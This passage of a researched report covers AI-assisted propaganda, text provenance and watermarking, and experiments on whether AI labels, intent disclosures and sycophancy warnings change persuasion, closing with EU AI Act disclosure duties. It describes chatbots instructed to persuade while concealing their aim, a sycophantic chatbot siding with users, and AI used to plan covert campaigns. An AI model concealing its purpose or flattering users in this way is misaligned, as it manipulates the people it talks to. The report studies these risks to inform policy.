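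Goldstein and DiResta (2024) argued in a June opinion piece, *Propagandists are using AI too*, that such reporting should become the industry norm, along with data sharing that would let outsiders check the companies' claims. Researchers could do this when Twitter regularly released posts from state-linked accounts. They also warned against exaggerating the threat, because doing so can itself undermine trust in elections.

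Goldstein was also cautious about the good news. "We should not over-index on OpenAI's most recent report," he told GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. A company can report only the operations it catches, and those are probably clumsier than the ones it misses, so low engagement among detected campaigns is weak evidence about the rest.

By 2026, company reports were revealing uses of AI that nobody could have found by studying posts. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) also reports foreign operators using ChatGPT and Claude for planning. Planning documents stay private, so a watermark or label on published text would not expose them. The company that runs the model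 may be the only outsider able to see them, which strengthens the case Goldstein and DiResta made in 2024. DiResta's October 2026 article acknowledges that it is still uncertain whether this work changes public opinion.

### Why provenance suits files better than copied text

Provenance methods record the origin of content when someone creates it, while detection tries to work backwards from a suspicious text. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of software companies, hardware makers, publishers and platforms, has written a technical standard for provenance. A camera or editing program attaches a record of when and how the file was made and what changes followed, then signs it cryptographically. If anyone alters the file or the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

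In 2025 Google began attaching C2PA records, which document a file's origin, to photos taken with its Pixel 10 phone. A photo can carry its record because it is a file, but people usually copy text out of the original document and paste it into a post, which leaves the record behind. Goldstein and colleagues thought that authenticating text widely might require changes to HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Developers could instead hide invisible characters among the words, but a propagandist who knew about the characters could remove them.

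Covert operators also depend on hiding the source of their propaganda, so they will not voluntarily attach an accurate record of its origin. Legal disclosure rules like the European Union's will not make an agency that already works through fake accounts do so.

Even an accurate record can leave the sponsor hidden, just as an accurate AI label can. Marovia's information ministry could set up a news site, have its clerk write the articles and sign every one. The signature would prove only that the articles came from that site and that nobody had altered them. One real operation built exactly this kind of respectable front. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from September 2026, Russia-linked operators used ChatGPT to create a research institute with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear.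 (Its posts reached few people.)

Provenance is more useful to honest publishers. If a newspaper signs its articles, readers who check the signature can spot an imitation on a lookalike website. Goldstein told Hanks in February 2024 that source credibility and provenance information may become more important now that anyone can produce fluent text, and he seems to have had readers' choices in mind.

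### When real material is called fake

As AI fakes improve, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim that AI made it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Goldstein and Andrew Lohn wrote about it for the Brennan Center for Justice in January 2024, in an essay listed in CSET's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* (2024). They examined what a liar expects to gain from a false denial and, according to CSET, found no complete solution.

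Provenance could help deter people from falsely claiming that a real recording is fake. Such a denial is riskier if the camera digitally signed the recording, because the other side can then produce strong evidence that it is genuine. Detection software is a weaker deterrent. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* points to unreliable detectors and to disputed recordings that experts could not confirm as real or fake.

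But if people learn to distrust anything without a provenance record, some liars will gain. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone will have no record to show, and the officers' lawyer can use that to cast doubt on the video. In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues worried that media literacy campaigns could have a similar effect. People who hear that any account might be a bot may use this to dismiss arguments they already dislike.

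## What happens when readers are told that AI wrote a message

In the 2023 report, Goldstein's team wrote that nobody knew how labeling a text as AI-generated would affect readers' beliefs, and that the effect might be unintuitive. They cited a 2019 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb host profiles. People trusted supposedly AI-written profiles about as much as human ones, but when told they were seeing a mixture, they trusted the ones they thought AI had written less. A label might therefore have little effect when someone reads a single text, and more when that text is one of many.

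Goldstein and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by calling for research on whether labels change how people engage with AI content and whether people believe the labels. Several teams have since run such experiments, mostly with policy arguments rather than real propaganda.

### One message, three stated authors

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. Unlike Goldstein and Tomz's experiment, which varied the actual author, this one varied only the stated author.

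The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told that AI wrote the message, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those told that a human wrote it. But the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

Messages labelled as AI-written were 0.11 points more persuasive than unlabelled ones, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label may still have reduced persuasion by up to about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total.

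The comparison with the human label leaves room for a larger effect. Messages with the AI label did 1.04 points worse, and the interval includes a gap of almost three points. Among older participants, the estimated gap was a significant 3.13 points. Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabelled message the right baseline for judging a labelling law, because human-written articles would carry no label. That holds for ordinary articles, but covert propaganda often comes with an invented human author. An accurate label on the Marovia article, for example, would replace the byline of Anna Reed, a nurse in Ohio.

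The label also described the AI more favorably than most real labels would. Participants read that the author was an "expert AI model" trained in US policy. The researchers had also corrected the messages' factual errors. In their preprint, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), who thanked Goldstein for his feedback, suggested that logical, fact-based writing may be unusually resistant to labels. A label might weaken a fake personal story more, since the story's appeal depends on readers believing that somebody lived it.

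### When people take the AI for a human

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI's persuasiveness in conversation depends on how it is introduced. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers introduced it to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in words that clearly meant a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points overall, and how GPT-4o was introduced made no significant difference.

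A newer experiment contradicts this. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to see a machine as more neutral, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

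Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or have grown warier of it in general. Their method may also have contributed. They excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, which left about 180. If weak arguments made people suspicious, these exclusions removed some of the people whom the chatbot had failed to persuade, and only from that group. The researchers found that the excluded people had similar prior beliefs, age and education to those who remained, but this does not show that they would have changed their minds as much. Boissin and colleagues kept the doubters in their main analysis.

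The stated author of a message seems to have only a small effect on most policy questions, but an AI may gain a real advantage by posing as a human when the subject is health, and perhaps on other personal subjects.

### An AI label compared with a notice of intent

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of notice in one experiment. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal.

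One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. The third saw the same label plus an intent disclosure, which quoted the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its aim. Opinion moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 with both the label and the intent disclosure.

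Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test, which the GPT-3 study lacked. They decided in advance that a difference smaller than 3.7 points would be negligible. The test rules out a larger difference in either direction if the 90% interval around the estimate lies between −3.7 and 3.7. After statistical adjustment, the estimate was 0.06 points and the interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well within those limits. The limit was generous, at nearly 30% of the chatbot's whole effect, but the interval extends only to a reduction of about two points.

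This is strong evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about covert articles. When the researchers asked people who they had talked to, 98% to 99% in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group with no notice, so the label gave them no new information. Readers of an article often don't know whether AI wrote it. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Their finding is therefore more relevant to propaganda articles, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their own results do not settle whether labels help in social media feeds.

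The intent disclosure gave people new information, which led them to argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative, but did not make them significantly angrier. The disclosure worked even though everyone in the experiment already knew that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy". Readers of covert propaganda don't get even that warning. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People may be put on guard more by reading that a chatbot was told to hide its purpose than by the purpose itself.

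DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people react similarly when they suspect a motive. ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, next to a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and these participants wrote and argued more. A milder version without the picture reduced the effect by 23%.

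In both experiments most people knew they were dealing with an AI, and their response changed when they learned whose interests it might serve. But much of the persuasive effect remained, half in the British experiment and almost three quarters in the American one. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result is also troubling because ChatGPT was giving people the consensus view of academic economists. A warning about motive can therefore keep people from correcting mistaken beliefs as well as protect them from propaganda.

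### How a label can lower a rating and leave the opinion alone

Many experiments find that people think less of a text with an AI label. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Half saw a version that ended with a notice saying ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it.

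These results are compatible because the two questions call for different judgements. Readers rating an article's accuracy have to judge its reliability, and who wrote it is relevant to that. When they say whether sanctions are hurting Marovia's hospitals, they may rely on the article's argument about insulin, which is just as easy to remember whoever wrote it. A reader can reasonably think the article might be wrong because an AI wrote it and still find the argument convincing.

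The loss of trust may also be too small to show up in opinions. Wang and colleagues' label lowered perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale. If a label also cut persuasion by 4%, the 9.74-point effect that Gallegos and colleagues found would fall by about 0.4 points, but their study was designed to detect a difference of three points.

Wang and colleagues also had no control group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the article changed anyone's support for the policy. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce.

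*Persuasion with Large Language Models* covers several other studies in which labels lowered ratings. Böhm and colleagues found that people thought the source of some advice was less competent when they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. Teigen and colleagues found that people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label, though this rating doesn't measure whether the arguments persuaded them. A label did affect what people said they would do in a study by Schneiders and colleagues. People were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but this preference disappeared when they knew it.

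Stronger warnings may have the same limits. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A plain AI notice had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it but did not significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right.

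The researchers describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but their results are less clear than that. The warning lowered the messages' perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and people's belief that the messages were right by 0.08, which was not. The two effects are nearly the same size. The interval around the second reaches 0.19, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest, so the warning could still have a modest benefit.

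### What happens to the texts without a label

When some items carry a warning, people may assume that items without one are accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. It is a particular problem for AI labels because people can write false propaganda without AI, and it will correctly carry no label.

Suppose a feed contains 100 false posts, and 20 of them have an AI label. If the label lowers belief in each of those 20 by four points, but its absence raises belief in each of the other 80 by one point, the two effects cancel out. If the platform labels fewer AI-written posts, an even smaller increase in belief in the unlabeled posts would cancel the benefit. Most false posts would probably go unlabeled, because short AI texts are hard to identify and covert operators won't label their own.

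The evidence that this happens is mixed. In a survey reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI-generated images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made images. The same paper discusses an experiment on headlines by Altay and Gilardi, who found no such spillover. The results may differ because one study used images and the other used text.

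In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight AI-written posts about health and food, half of them false, and put a red AI label on some at random. The label made true posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible. They suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes a good explanation less believable.

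Another explanation is that the label made people less sure of their judgement. The researchers chose true posts that scored above 3.5 out of 5 for credibility in a pretest and false ones that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. If an unfamiliar label pushes every answer towards the middle of the scale, true posts will lose credibility and false ones will gain it, whatever people think of AI. Testing posts that start near the midpoint would help separate the two explanations.

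Lin and Zhang's participants also saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, as people would in a real feed, whereas Gallegos and colleagues showed each person a single message. If the Airbnb result holds for political text, the single-message design would understate the effect of labels on social media.

### Telling readers which state is behind a message

An AI label doesn't tell readers who sponsored a message. The closest thing to a sponsor label that platforms have widely used is the "state-affiliated media" tag, which Twitter introduced in August 2020 and dropped in April 2023. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports a test of the tag's actual design on 2,555 Americans in May 2022. On a four-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of false tweets at 1.92 without the tag and 1.96 with it. A fact-check label lowered the rating to 1.73.

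Most people hadn't noticed the tags, which were in small grey text under the account name. Only 14.6% to 31.3% correctly recalled the tag they had seen, depending on its wording, compared with 52.1% for the fact-check label. Some may also have misunderstood the term "state-affiliated media". A third of participants said they had at least moderate trust in such media, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the tags made these participants believe false tweets more.

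More visible notices about Russian state media have worked better. The same paper describes two experiments: Arnold and colleagues put a red alert symbol and a notice under tweets, and Nassetta and Gross placed a notice directly on a video. Both teams found that notices tended to reduce belief in false content about election fraud. Even so, only 51% of Nassetta and Gross's participants who saw a tag could identify the Russian outlet RT as state-funded, compared with just over 40% of those who saw none.

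These results suggest that readers do care about a hostile sponsor if they notice the warning. But RT publishes under its own name, so a platform can tag it without an investigation. Someone has to find out who runs a covert site before a platform can tag it, and platforms usually delete such accounts at that point instead.

### What European law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires AI disclosure. Three of its requirements are relevant here.

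| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| Mark AI output in a form that machines can read | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material |
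| Disclose that AI generated or manipulated a published text | Whoever uses the AI, if the text informs the public on matters of public interest | Texts that have had human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility |

Each duty also exempts certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The duty for published text does not apply to purely personal, non-professional use of AI.

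Article 50 became applicable on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI had taken effect. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The only transparency duty it delayed was machine-readable marking. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. That date has passed, so all three duties now apply. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

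Under the law's exceptions, a provider could argue that a chatbot like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested needs no notice, because nearly everyone in their unlabelled group knew that they were talking to an AI. The law would still require a notice where the AI could pass for a person, and people might learn something new from it there.

The exception for published text is more troubling because the human review that improved GPT-3's results in the 2024 study can also remove the duty to label an article, if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A propaganda site with a named publisher might try to claim this exception, but it might not succeed, since the Commission's guidelines describe the exceptions in more detail than the Act does. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* warns that the guidelines may narrow an exception that seems to apply based on the Act's text alone.

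None of the three duties requires anyone to reveal a message's sponsor or purpose. A separate law on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, requires advertisements to name their sponsors but does not govern chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as a model for rules on persuasive AI. They acknowledge a drawback for honest users, because people who saw the intent disclosure judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might get the same reaction. Because a dishonest campaign could misreport its instructions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit.
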